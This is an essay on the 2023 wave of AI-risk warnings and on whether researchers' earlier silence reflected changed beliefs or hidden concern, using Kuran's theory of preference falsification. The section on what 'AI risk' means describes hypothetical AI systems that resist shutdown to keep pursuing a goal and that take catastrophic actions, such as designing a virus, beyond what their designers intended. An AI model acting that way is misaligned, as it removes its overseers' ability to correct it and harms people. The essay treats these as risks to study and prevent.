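# The conditions under which AI researchers voice concern about AI risk

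## The warnings of 2023 and the question they raise

In the spring and summer of 2023, some of the most eminent researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publicly warned that the technology they had helped to build might one day cause a global catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Several had never given such a warning before. They made the case in open letters, interviews, essays and testimony to legislators. Among them were university professors, the heads of leading AI companies, and two of the three scientists who had shared computing's highest prize for the methods behind modern AI. Philosophers and a small number of AI researchers had argued for the same idea for years, but most of the profession had been indifferent. The 2023 wave, meaning the warnings made between March and the end of that year, differed from these earlier arguments in the standing of the people who gave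 them.

### From ChatGPT to the summer of 2023

Two OpenAI releases preceded the warnings. The company opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). ChatGPT is a program that converses in writing using a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free research preview and listed its faults, including answers that sounded plausible but were wrong. Mannie (2023) reported for Global News that it still reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

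GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported that it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom tenth. It still made things up, as Guzman (2023) noted in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*.

The first collective warning came within weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, dates the letter 22 March. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* says that its founder, a Montreal computer scientist,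 signed on 29 March. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed early on, and the count eventually passed 31,000. The letter raised propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control over civilisation in a single paragraph, so readers could not tell from a signature which worry had moved the signer. Bengio partly explained his own reasons in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post on his site. He wrote that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that his immediate fear was what malicious or careless people might do with these tools. He added that it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous.

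Geoffrey Hinton had not signed. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he was leaving Google. He explained the same day, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google to speak about* (2023), that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. On 3 May he told a technology conference that he was "sounding the alarm". MIT Sloan reported that he now saw AI as a fairly imminent threat to humanity's survival. Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had already voiced alarm about AI, but the Associated Press observed in *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) that insiders' concerns attracted particular attention.

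On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio, the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. According to O'Brien, who covered the statement for the Associated Press, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had declined to sign the March pause letter and had rejected a voluntary pause. Executives from all three companies signed the May statement, which did not commit them to any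 particular remedy.

On 23 May, Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims about how an AI system might come to harm humanity. In June he answered the usual objections in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he opened by saying that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry. On 25 July he made the argument to a United States Senate subcommittee in the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). The most personal of these texts, dated 12 August, was *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In it he asked why able colleagues who shared his values disagreed so strongly about the danger, and he asked the same question about himself.

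### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

The third laureate was Yann LeCun. He, Hinton and Bengio received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for research on neural networks that led to large language models. Neural networks are programs built from many simple connected units, and they learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. *Neural Net Worth*, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes what each laureate contributed. Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, an algorithm that measures the error in a network's output and passes it backwards through the layers to adjust each connection. LeCun devised convolutional networks, which repeat the same feature detectors across an image. Bengio contributed word embeddings, which represent words as patterns of activation so that a network can work with their meanings.

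In early 2023 Hinton was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and worked part-time at Google. Bengio taught at the University of Montreal and directed Mila, the AI institute he had founded. LeCun worked at both New York University and Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. Hinton did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics until October 2024, so it did not add to his authority at the time of the warnings.

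Hinton and Bengio were, by the Center for AI Safety's count, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. They also had a record of being right when their profession thought them wrong. When Hinton began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, neural networks were in disrepute, and he told *Communications of the ACM* that people had thought he was "completely crazy" to pursue them. LeCun remembered reading a paper of Hinton's that used coded language to get around the taboo on the subject. The wider field accepted neural networks in 2012, when Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a large margin. Many working researchers had therefore lived through a time when capable scientists disguised an unpopular opinion that later proved correct.

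The warnings also deserved attention because they called the speakers' own life's work into question. Time quoted Bengio on how hard it was to realise that work he had thought would be a great thing for humanity "may actually be catastrophic". People do not usually say this about their careers for convenience, but saying it does not prove them right. Being skilled at designing neural networks does not make someone skilled at forecasting what societies will do with them, and Bengio himself said that the question required expertise in several fields besides AI.

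The three laureates, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, did not agree either. The Center for AI Safety's release noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. Bengio's testimony suggests that a disagreement over timing cannot easily explain this. He told the senators that all three now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. Hinton, he said, believed the necessary ingredients were probably already known, whereas he and LeCun believed that present systems still lacked something essential to reasoning. Bengio therefore agreed with LeCun on the technical question but shared Hinton's concern about the danger. LeCun's opinion is given here only as Bengio reported it, but if the report is accurate, expecting human-level AI sooner was not enough by itself to make a researcher alarmed.

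### What "AI risk" means

In the debate of 2023, "AI risk" usually meant the danger that people would lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, or that someone would use such systems to cause catastrophic harm. People also use the term more broadly, for almost anything that can go wrong with a computer system.

Misuse is the easier risk to picture. A model that can help a chemist design a medicine can also help someone else design a weapon, and Bengio argued before the Senate that AI would make such work possible for many people who now lack the training.

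Loss of control could begin when someone gives a goal to a very capable system that can plan. The system cannot reach the goal if somebody switches it off, so avoiding shutdown becomes part of its plan, although nobody asked for that. If the system is more capable than the people who try to switch it off, they may not be able to. Complete instructions would solve the problem, if anyone could write them. Bengio compared the task to drafting a contract, because no contract covers every circumstance and a party can keep to the letter of it while defeating its purpose. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he gave the example of an AI that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus to reduce the human population, because its instructions were not clear enough about what counted as harm. Researchers call the difficulty of making a system pursue what its designers intend the alignment problem. David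 Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped to push for the extinction statement, told O'Brien that the argument does not require a machine that is conscious or hates anyone.

Concern about bias, jobs or misinformation differs from concern about AI risk mainly in its evidence. A lender's algorithm that turns down applicants of colour at a higher rate does harm today, and researchers can count the people affected and courts can hear their cases. The systems that figure in AI risk do not exist yet, as Bengio acknowledged in May. Some critics concluded that talk of extinction drew attention away from real injuries. In a post that Goudarzi quotes, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared such talk to shouting about a monster so that nobody would look at the companies' own practices. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, replied that society could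 deal with both kinds of harm at once. The two kinds also overlap. Bengio counted severe damage to democracy and human rights among the catastrophes, and disinformation on a large enough scale could cause such damage without killing anyone.

The June FAQ also contains a small poll that takes the worry apart. Bengio asked his readers for four probabilities, on the assumption that society passes no relevant new regulation:

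- $P_A$, that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford;
- $P_B$, given A, that someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic;
- $P_C$, given A, that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
- $P_D$, given A and either B or C, that existing defences will protect humanity.

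The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

$$P_A \times \bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr) \times (1-P_D).$$

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. If all four values are set to one half for illustration, the product is about 19 per cent. Lowering $P_A$ alone to 5 per cent reduces it to about 2 per cent. Somebody who thought superhuman AI was far off could therefore accept every other step of the argument and still see little to worry about in the coming decade.

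### The subject among researchers before 2023

Many machine-learning researchers seem to have reasoned that way. Bengio's August essay lists arguments that he had once accepted and said were still common in the field. Human-level AI was decades or centuries away. Existing systems were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. Society would gain large benefits long before any danger arose. And nobody could design safety measures yet, because the eventual technology would probably look nothing like the current one.

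The opposing case was in print. The references to the pause letter include the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Russell's *Human Compatible* of 2019 and several technical papers from 2022. Russell was an established AI researcher, and Bengio had read his book before publication. But when *Communications of the ACM* interviewed the three laureates in 2019 about how society should use AI, the published article mentioned different dangers. Hinton worried about autonomous weapons, and LeCun about state surveillance and companies that ignored bias in their algorithms. LeCun also said that the smartest systems of the day had less common sense than a house cat. Bengio had helped write a declaration on responsible AI development.

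Those who did raise the matter could damage their reputations. Krueger told O'Brien that people used to mock him for his concern about existential risk. Critics commonly dismissed such concerns as "science fiction", and Bengio's response to that objection changed within a few months. In his post about the pause letter, he asked himself whether the concerns were science fiction and answered by pointing to existing harms, such as discrimination and armed drones. By August he was also defending the speculative part, writing that nuclear power and spaceflight had been science fiction too before somebody achieved them.

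### Four explanations

That difference between spring and August could mean that he changed his mind, or equally that he had become more willing to say in public what he already suspected. The two texts alone are not enough to tell which. The same uncertainty applies to the whole wave of warnings. Outsiders saw a change in public views (what people said and signed under their own names), but they could not see private views (what the same people believed and would have said if nobody could hold it against them).

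A researcher might come to speak up in one of four ways. New evidence or a new argument may have changed their private view, and their public view followed. They may have been worried for years, but felt free to say so only when they had less to lose by speaking. They may have avoided thinking the possibility through, because the conclusion would be painful or inconvenient, and then stopped avoiding it. Or they may have gained a reason to sound worried, whatever they thought in private.

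People close to the events made statements that fit each of these accounts. Hinton said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) that he had "suddenly switched" his views. Hendrycks told O'Brien that many researchers had been talking quietly among themselves and that the organisers had to get them to "come out of the closet". Bengio wrote that he had been "looking the other way". Critics complained that AI companies advertised the power of their products by calling them dangerous. More than one of these accounts may be true of the same person, and the mix may differ between a professor such as Bengio and the head of a company.

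The answer affects what anyone can infer from silence. If the signatories of 2023 had long been worried, then the silence of earlier years was a poor guide to what experts believed, and the silence of colleagues who have still not spoken may be no better. If they had changed their minds, the earlier silence was sincere, and the warnings reflect how well-informed people responded to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers who had avoided thinking about the risk don't fit neatly into either case, since even an honest answer from them before 2023 would have been that they had not faced the question. Where a speaker stood to gain from sounding worried, a listener has reason to discount the warning, but not to assume that it is false.

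## Preference falsification and the other reasons for silence

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification in 1987 for conveying a preference that differs from one's own because of what other people might think or do. He wanted to explain how a government that most of its subjects dislike can look secure for years and then collapse within weeks. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) examines the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, still told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. Kuran argues that Iranians who had turned against the Shah misled the government, foreign observers and one another by keeping quiet or professing loyalty while the opposition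 looked weak.

AI researchers had no secret police to fear before 2023, but milder pressure can be enough to make people hide their views. Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* covers American opinions on affirmative action as well as communism in Eastern Europe and caste in India. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, singled out an example from the book, an experiment in which people had to say which lines were the same length. Although the answer was obvious, 32 per cent of the subjects repeated a wrong answer that the experimenter's confederates had given first.

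### What a person weighs before speaking

By a private preference Kuran means the position a person would take in a secret ballot. A public preference is the position the person conveys to others. In the 1989 paper he places both on a scale from 0 to 1 and calls them $x$ and $y$. For AI, 0 could stand for "there is no serious danger of catastrophe" and 1 for "preventing a catastrophe should be a global priority". What a person gets out of taking the public position $y$ is then

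$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(1-|x-y|).$$

$R$ is the reputational part. It covers the friendship, support and sense of importance that people give to those on their own side, and it grows with the number who already take that side in public. $N$ is the value of integrity, which is greatest when the public and private positions match and shrinks as they move apart. A researcher at $x=1$ who publicly takes position 0 gives up more integrity than a researcher at $x=0.6$ who does the same, so if both face the same pressure, the more worried one should speak first. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the people who most strongly preferred the Shah stayed on his side longest.

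In his 1995 book, Kuran renames integrity "expressive utility" and adds "intrinsic utility", the value to the person of the outcome itself. His earlier formula left out the outcome because one citizen's opinion hardly affects it. The same is true of most researchers' opinions, but probably not those of a Turing laureate whose warning can reach a Senate subcommittee. Rasmusen pointed out that people who expect to influence a decision may exaggerate or tone down their position for effect. For instance, a researcher who feared extinction might talk to legislators about disinformation because she thought they would take it more seriously. Kuran's term "preference falsification" does not cover this, because she would be choosing a tactic rather than protecting herself.

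Outsiders who see a researcher's name on a public statement about AI risk can't easily tell whether her beliefs changed or speaking became less harmful to her. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a researcher thinks AI may one day cause a catastrophe. Saying so in public is worth 3 to her, counting both the relief of honesty and any good the warning might do. The harm to her from mockery, lost collaborators and trouble at work would be 5, so she stays silent. If the harm falls to 2, she speaks, although her beliefs haven't changed. If the harm stays at 5 but a new AI system convinces her that the danger is much closer, speaking becomes worth 6 to her, and she speaks in this case too.

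The two changes can also combine. If the worth of speaking rises to 4 while the downside falls to 3.5, she speaks, though neither change would have been enough alone. Her decision then can't be attributed only to her beliefs or only to the smaller downside. If the worth had instead risen from 3 to 4.5 over several years while the downside stayed at 5, she would have remained silent and nobody would have noticed the change. A researcher's beliefs can shift unseen in this way before 2023, so "they had changed their minds" and "they were already worried" may describe the same person at different dates.

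Silence is good evidence that researchers are not worried only when speaking up is easy. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 50 are worried and the other 50 say nothing. If speaking up is so hard that 45 of the worried also keep quiet, then 45 of the 95 silent researchers are worried, or nearly half, and a listener learns almost nothing from their silence. If speaking up is easy and only 10 of the worried keep quiet, then 10 of the 60 silent researchers are worried, or about 17 per cent.

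Rasmusen complained that Kuran took reputational utility largely for granted and did not explain why people should care about someone else's preferences. In *Social Norms of Beliefs*, Golman proposes that they care because they treat an opinion as a signal of the speaker's values. Scientists may also treat it as a signal of competence. The Cambridge researcher David Krueger told O'Brien that some colleagues hesitated because they did not want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic". If he was right, part of the reputational risk came from a misunderstanding of the argument, and a clearer public explanation could have reduced that risk without making anyone more worried about AI.

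The economist Arnold Kling, in *Podcast on Preference Falsification*, objected to the word "preference" because economists use it for consumer choices, while many of the standard examples concern political beliefs or signals. His point also applies to AI risk. Whether AI could cause human extinction is a question of fact, while how much effort society should spend on preventing it is partly a question of preference. The extinction statement takes the risk for granted and calls for making it a priority, so a signature expresses both a belief and a preference. Kuran uses a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misrepresenting what one knows or understands, and he observes that people who hide a preference usually have to hide their reasons for it too. A researcher who concealed her fear of AI would probably hide both her preference and the belief behind it, and the looser use of "preference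 falsification" covers both.

### Silence with other causes

Preference falsification is only one reason why a field might look calm. The most similar is self-censorship, in which a person withholds a private view rather than conveying a different one. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* describes a survey that found both among students. Researchers at Northwestern University confidentially interviewed 1,452 students there and at the University of Michigan. On gender identity, 78 per cent said that they censored themselves, and more than 80 per cent said that they had handed in classwork that misrepresented their views to agree with a professor.

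The line between falsifying a view and censoring oneself is harder to draw in conversation than in an essay. Suppose a journalist asks a worried researcher whether people could lose control of AI, and she truthfully replies that she works on more immediate problems. If she wants the journalist to conclude that she is not worried, she is falsifying her view, because a public view includes what a person deliberately lets others infer. If she only wants to change the subject, she is censoring herself, although the published quotation would be the same in both cases.

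Some researchers are silent because they do not believe in the danger. Bengio recalled that many in the field thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and someone who thinks so has no concern to hide. But suppose a researcher says that the problem is "too far off to worry about" and half believes it, and that she puts the chance of a catastrophe in her lifetime at one in ten. Her remark is honest if she would write in a secret ballot that a one-in-ten chance, decades from now, is not worth her attention, and false if she would write that it frightens her. She may not know which she would write until she had to. Kuran's definition works best for people with a settled opinion, and before 2023 many researchers may not have had one.

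People also form opinions by watching others. Rasmusen raised this point against Kuran with the example of a supper party in a Korean restaurant, where the guests let one person choose the dishes because they trust that person's judgement, not because they fear a reaction. Similarly, a graduate student might read an argument for AI risk, feel alarmed, notice that her supervisor is not alarmed, and decide that she has misunderstood something. Her calm would then be sincere, even if her supervisor's was an act. Kuran himself discusses in the 1995 book how one person's falsification can produce real disbelief in someone else. So evidence that many researchers were sincerely unconcerned before 2023 would not rule out that their seniors were hiding concern.

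In *Collective Errors and Errors about the Collective*, Miller and Prentice (1994) use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for wrongly thinking that one is alone in a belief or feeling that one's peers share. The year before, they had reported that Princeton undergraduates were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. A paper hosted by Princeton University describes how such an error can arise among first-year students. Each student knows that he looks at ease because he is trying not to stand out, but he takes the other students' ease as proof that they really do fit in.

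Pluralistic ignorance often accompanies preference falsification, but each can occur alone. Ten colleagues might tell one another that they are worried but censor themselves in public because their employer would object. They would have no mistaken beliefs about each other. In another group of ten worried colleagues, each might wrongly assume that the rest are unconcerned, and none might raise the subject because it has no place in their daily work, even though they aren't afraid to discuss it. Sharing the results of an anonymous poll might immediately start a conversation in the second group, but the first group would learn nothing from it.

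The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described what she called the spiral of silence. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions are gaining and losing ground. Those who think their own opinion is losing ground censor themselves, which makes it look rarer still, and more of its holders then fall silent. The spiral therefore depends on how opinion seems to be moving. An employee who has signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract clause that forbids her to criticise her company, may stay silent even while opinion moves strongly in her favour. If she also dreads being the odd one out at lunch, she has two reasons for silence, and leaving the company would remove only the first.

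Motivated avoidance fits Kuran's 1989 model least well, because the model assumes that everyone already has a private preference. Someone who never lets herself finish an unwelcome line of thought has no definite preference to conceal. Bengio may have been describing this state when he said he had been "looking the other way." Suppose a researcher once worked through the argument for AI risk, found no mistake in it, and has not gone back to it since. She might tick "unlikely" on an anonymous form without feeling that she was lying, because anonymity removes her fear of other people but not her reluctance to think about the argument. She might give different odds if someone asked her to bet a month's salary on it.

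### Hendrycks's claim in four premises

The best-known claim that the concern already existed came from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. On the day the extinction statement appeared, he told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that it was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had until then voiced their concerns only in private (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He said there was a common misconception, "even in the A.I. community", that there were only "a handful of doomers", when in fact "many people privately would express concerns about these things". He made similar remarks to O'Brien.

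In these interviews, Hendrycks claimed that people said things in private that they did not say in public. He also claimed that members of the field underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried, a case of pluralistic ignorance. Most of what he described is self-censorship. Neither claim amounts to preference falsification in the strict sense, since he did not accuse anyone of publicly denying a danger they believed in.

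Hendrycks was well placed to know, because he had been asking people to sign. But he was also campaigning, and stood to benefit if his opinion looked more common than people supposed. Neither article names anyone who had kept quiet or gives a number, and "concerns" could mean anything from mild unease to real fear of extinction. The people who confided in him were probably those who expected his sympathy. His remarks are good evidence that such people existed, but much weaker evidence of how common they were.

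As an explanation of the whole 2023 wave, the claim needs four premises:

1. Many researchers were already seriously concerned about AI risk before 2023.
2. They kept this concern from the public.
3. They kept it from the public because speaking was costly.
4. In 2023 the cost fell, and this explains the timing of the warnings better than new evidence does.

Hendrycks's remarks support the first two. Krueger's account of mockery and of colleagues afraid of sounding mystical supports the third. But a worried researcher could have had other reasons to say nothing. She might have thought that a warning would do no good, that the subject was outside her expertise, or that talk of very powerful machines would only encourage people to build them. If so, she hid her private view, but not out of the fear that Kuran's theory requires.

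The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, and the first three could all be true without it. Suppose that a hundred researchers were hiding their worry in 2022 and that the penalties for speaking stayed the same. GPT-4 might then have frightened them enough to speak anyway. Their concern would have been old, but new evidence would explain why they spoke when they did. ChatGPT probably both provided new evidence and made speaking easier. It was more capable than many researchers had expected, and it made the future of AI an ordinary subject of conversation, so a warning sounded less eccentric. The order of events in the spring of 2023 cannot separate these two effects, since both would have appeared in the same months.

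### What each explanation predicts

We can learn more from evidence on which the four explanations disagree. The table shows what to expect under each from anonymous answers, from the timing of speech around a change of job, and from people for whom the consequences of speaking never changed. The last group consists of people who always had little to lose by speaking and people who had as much to lose at the end of 2023 as at the start.

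| Explanation | Anonymous answers before and after 2023 | Speech and job changes | People whose costs never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern already held; the cost of speaking fell | High concern before 2023, with little change afterwards | People speak soon after they leave an employer, retire or gain security | Those with little to lose spoke before 2023; those with much to lose stay silent |
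| Belief change | Low concern before 2023, then a rise after ChatGPT and GPT-4 | People speak soon after new evidence, whatever their job; some resign because they have changed their minds | Both sorts begin to speak in 2023, if the new evidence persuades them strongly enough |
| End of motivated avoidance | Low concern or many "don't know" answers before 2023, then a rise | People speak after something forces them to think; a job change matters if it removes a reason for not thinking | They may begin in 2023, if colleagues' warnings or the new systems make the subject hard to avoid |
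| New incentive to sound worried | Little change, and less concern than the same people express in public | People speak when a warning might bring funding, a post or favourable rules | They do not change unless a warning offers them some gain |

Of the four explanations, all but motivated avoidance fit Kuran's formula. A change of belief alters $x$, while a fall in the penalty for speaking alters only $R$. In the fourth explanation $R$ also changes, but because the reward for sounding worried becomes large enough to attract people whose $x$ is low. Kuran contrasts his model with an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, which leaves out integrity. In Tullock's model, people join a revolution as soon as they stand to gain from it, even if they privately detest its programme. A researcher who signed a warning to get funding would behave as Tullock supposed. If she did not believe the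 warning, she would also be falsifying her preference, in the opposite direction from the one Hendrycks described.

Anonymous surveys are the clearest way to distinguish long-held concern from a change in belief. Suppose that 30 per cent of researchers expressed serious concern in an anonymous survey in 2022 and 32 per cent did so a year later, while the number of public warnings multiplied. The natural explanation would be that researchers had less to lose by speaking out. A rise from 10 to 30 per cent would suggest that beliefs had changed, but it would fit the end of motivated avoidance almost as well. An interviewer would have to separate those two explanations by finding out whether people had met a new argument or had finally paid attention to one they already knew.

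Job changes are easier to observe but harder to interpret. When someone resigns and then issues a warning, as Hinton did, the job may have kept them from speaking earlier, or they may have recently changed their mind and resigned in order to speak. The order of events is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing when the worry began. A job change that the person did not choose, such as compulsory retirement or the expiry of a contract, would be a cleaner test.

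A researcher who never had much to lose, said nothing for years, and then spoke in 2023 would count against the claim that the concern was already there. So would one who still had a great deal to lose and spoke anyway. Both are hard to find, because even a retired professor has former students, friends in the field and a reputation to protect, and speaking became less socially risky for nearly everybody once famous colleagues had begun to do it.

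### Recollections and the problem of testing

Kuran gives a reason to be wary of people who say afterwards that they had privately agreed. After a revolution succeeds, he writes, it is prudent to exaggerate one's part in it, and many people claim to have lost faith in the old regime earlier than they did. Those who served it have a strong incentive to say that they did so only from fear of reprisals. Historians who believe these accounts overestimate how much discontent there was before the revolution. Similarly, Kuran notes, more people claim to have voted for the winner of an election than actually did.

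Honest people can also misremember what they used to think. Kuran cites experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which subjects who learned how an event had turned out overestimated how much they had known beforehand. Training reduced the error but did not remove it. A researcher who had one uneasy conversation about AI in 2019 might sincerely recall it in June 2023 as the beginning of a long private worry.

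The incentives in AI differ somewhat from those in a revolution, however, because no one punished researchers for having been unconcerned. Researchers who say they had worried for years may have to explain why they kept building the technology, so "I changed my mind" is often the more comfortable answer. Recollections of the 2023 wave may therefore err in either direction. An early critic of the industry might exaggerate how long she had been worried, while the head of a laboratory might have reason to understate it.

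Kuran also argues that historians look for large causes of large events and overlook small ones, because a small cause seems out of proportion to its result. Those who favour belief change as an explanation could make the same mistake with ChatGPT, because its release was so conspicuous. Before crediting it with everything that followed, they should ask whether the evidence about AI changed as much in those months as the public statements did.

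A more basic objection is that nobody can test a claim about hidden opinions. If a researcher says he was secretly worried, a supporter of the theory counts that as confirmation. If he says he was not, the supporter can reply that he is still hiding it. Calm before the wave cannot settle the question, since preference falsification and real unconcern would both produce it. Used in this way, the theory could explain any pattern of speech and silence, and we would learn nothing from it about AI researchers in particular.

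Kuran sees "some validity" in the complaint that the data needed to detect preference falsification are not readily available. He replies that people collect data once a theory gives them a reason to, and he points to work by Noelle-Neumann's Allensbach Institute on measuring the gap between private and public opinion. Pollsters could also test for preference falsification by imitating the secret ballot in his definition. Even so, direct evidence remains limited in authoritarian states, where scholars have applied the idea most often. Confidential interviews do not settle the matter on their own. In the student survey described by Econlib, 88 per cent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did, and one reader of the post asked whether that answer might itself be preference falsification.

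A list experiment gives people better protection. The pollster shows half the respondents, chosen at random, a list of harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "AI could cause human extinction this century". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40 per cent of respondents accept the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own answer to it. The pollster can compare this figure with the share who accept the statement when asked openly. A clear gap would be evidence of concealment, and no gap would be evidence against it. The method doesn't identify people who have avoided forming an opinion, and an experiment run now measures only what researchers currently conceal. To study the opinions of 2021 and 2022, historians need answers and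 private documents from those years. Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution relied almost entirely on papers from before 1789, because he had found that Frenchmen of every background later tried to hide what they had once thought.

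## Working for an AI company, and leaving it

Some of the penalties an AI company employee faces for speaking out can be written into her contract, such as a clause that lets the company cancel her shares. Such a clause is dated, written evidence, whereas a professor's fear of mockery leaves few traces, so employment is one of the few areas where outsiders can see a restraint on speech for themselves. When an employee resigns, they may also see what happens once some of that restraint ends.

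Employees who leave an AI company remain under some restraints on speaking out, and may take on new ones. These restraints depend largely on equity, the shares or share-like rights that make up a large part of many AI researchers' pay. Equity vests in stages, which means that employees own each portion only after they have worked for a set period.

| Restraint | What it discourages | After the employee leaves |
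|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality duty | Revealing unpublished facts about models, tests and plans | Continues |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts | May continue for life; some companies ask for it only at the exit |
| Unvested equity | Anything that might lead to dismissal before the shares vest | Ends, because she forfeits the shares |
| Vested equity that the company can cancel | Anything the company might punish | Continues for as long as the company keeps that power |
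| Review of publications | Papers that managers dislike | Ends for new work, though she still may not use confidential material |
| Fear of dismissal | Open dissent | Ends, though she may worry about her next employer |
| Loyalty to colleagues | Remarks that would harm people she works with | Usually weakens |
| Listeners' distrust of anyone on the payroll | Speaking at all, since fewer people will believe her | Shrinks, unless she still owns shares |

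Neither a confidentiality duty nor a non-disparagement agreement would normally stop someone from saying that AI might cause human extinction, because that opinion reveals no secret and criticises no company. Saying that a particular company's safety tests are too weak could breach both. Contracts can therefore explain silence about particular companies more easily than silence about AI risk in general. In practice the two subjects are hard to keep apart, because a journalist who hears that a former employee fears extinction will ask what the employee saw at work.

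Distrust of company employees makes speaking less useful rather than more harmful, and it affects praise as well as criticism. According to Fast Company Middle East's *‘Godfather of AI’ quit Google to speak freely of the dangers*, Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had good things to say about Google and that they would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore".

### Hinton's reasons for leaving Google

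Hinton had worked half-time at Google for ten years when he left at the end of April 2023. The *New York Times* reported that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He objected to the suggestion that he had left to attack his employer. He wrote of discussing the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" and, DW reported, added that the company had "acted very responsibly".

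In later accounts, he gave his age as his first reason for leaving. In June 2024 he told interviewers from the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he had left "because I was old" and had "used the opportunity to warn". A year later he said on a podcast that he had left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said he was making more mistakes when he programmed, which annoyed him. He also said he had chosen the exact date so that he could talk freely about AI safety at a conference organised by MIT Technology Review.

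Hinton mentioned his age from the beginning, so it does not seem to be a later revision of his story. The blog post *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review* quotes his remark of 2 May 2023 that he was "getting too old to do technical work" that required remembering many details. That same month, Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* gave Hinton's age as one reason for leaving and his change of mind about digital intelligence as another.

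These reasons are compatible because they explain different things. He retired because of his age, and he chose that week because of the conference. He left before the conference rather than after it because he wanted to ignore Google's interests. None of these reasons explains why he had a warning to give, which depended on how his beliefs had changed over the preceding months. If they hadn't changed, he would probably still have retired in 2023, but without giving a warning.

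By Hinton's account, Google had done very little to restrict him. The company had encouraged him to stay and told him he could do whatever he liked on AI safety. But he said on the podcast that "you kind of censor yourself" at a big company, because it feels wrong to damage your employer "even if you could get away with it". Money does not seem to have held him back either. He had joined Google at 65 to earn several million dollars, so that his son, who has learning difficulties, would always have a home, and after ten years he had the money. One commentator, writing for the engineering institution IET, took him to believe that a senior employee should not publicly mix technical judgements with political and moral ones.

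This is self-censorship, but Kuran's reputational term does not account for it, because Hinton described a scruple he would have felt even if nobody had reacted.

Hinton did not stay entirely quiet while he worked at Google. Digital Trends noted that he had voiced even greater concerns weeks before he resigned. In March 2023, CBS News asked him whether AI might wipe out humanity, and he answered that it was "not inconceivable". Fortune also quoted him as saying that people would "have to think hard" about how to control computers that could improve themselves. He did not sign the pause letter, but that is weak evidence that his job restrained him, because Brown reported that he thought it naive to expect anyone to stop developing AI. Employment seems to have shaped his tone and delayed his fullest statement by weeks or months, but it cannot account for the decades when, by his account, he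 did not believe the danger was near.

### Gebru and the review of "sensitive topics"

Google had restricted other researchers more tightly. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper. She had written it with Emily Bender and others about the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and the ease with which readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions, including that the company tell her who had objected, and wrote that if it did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave.

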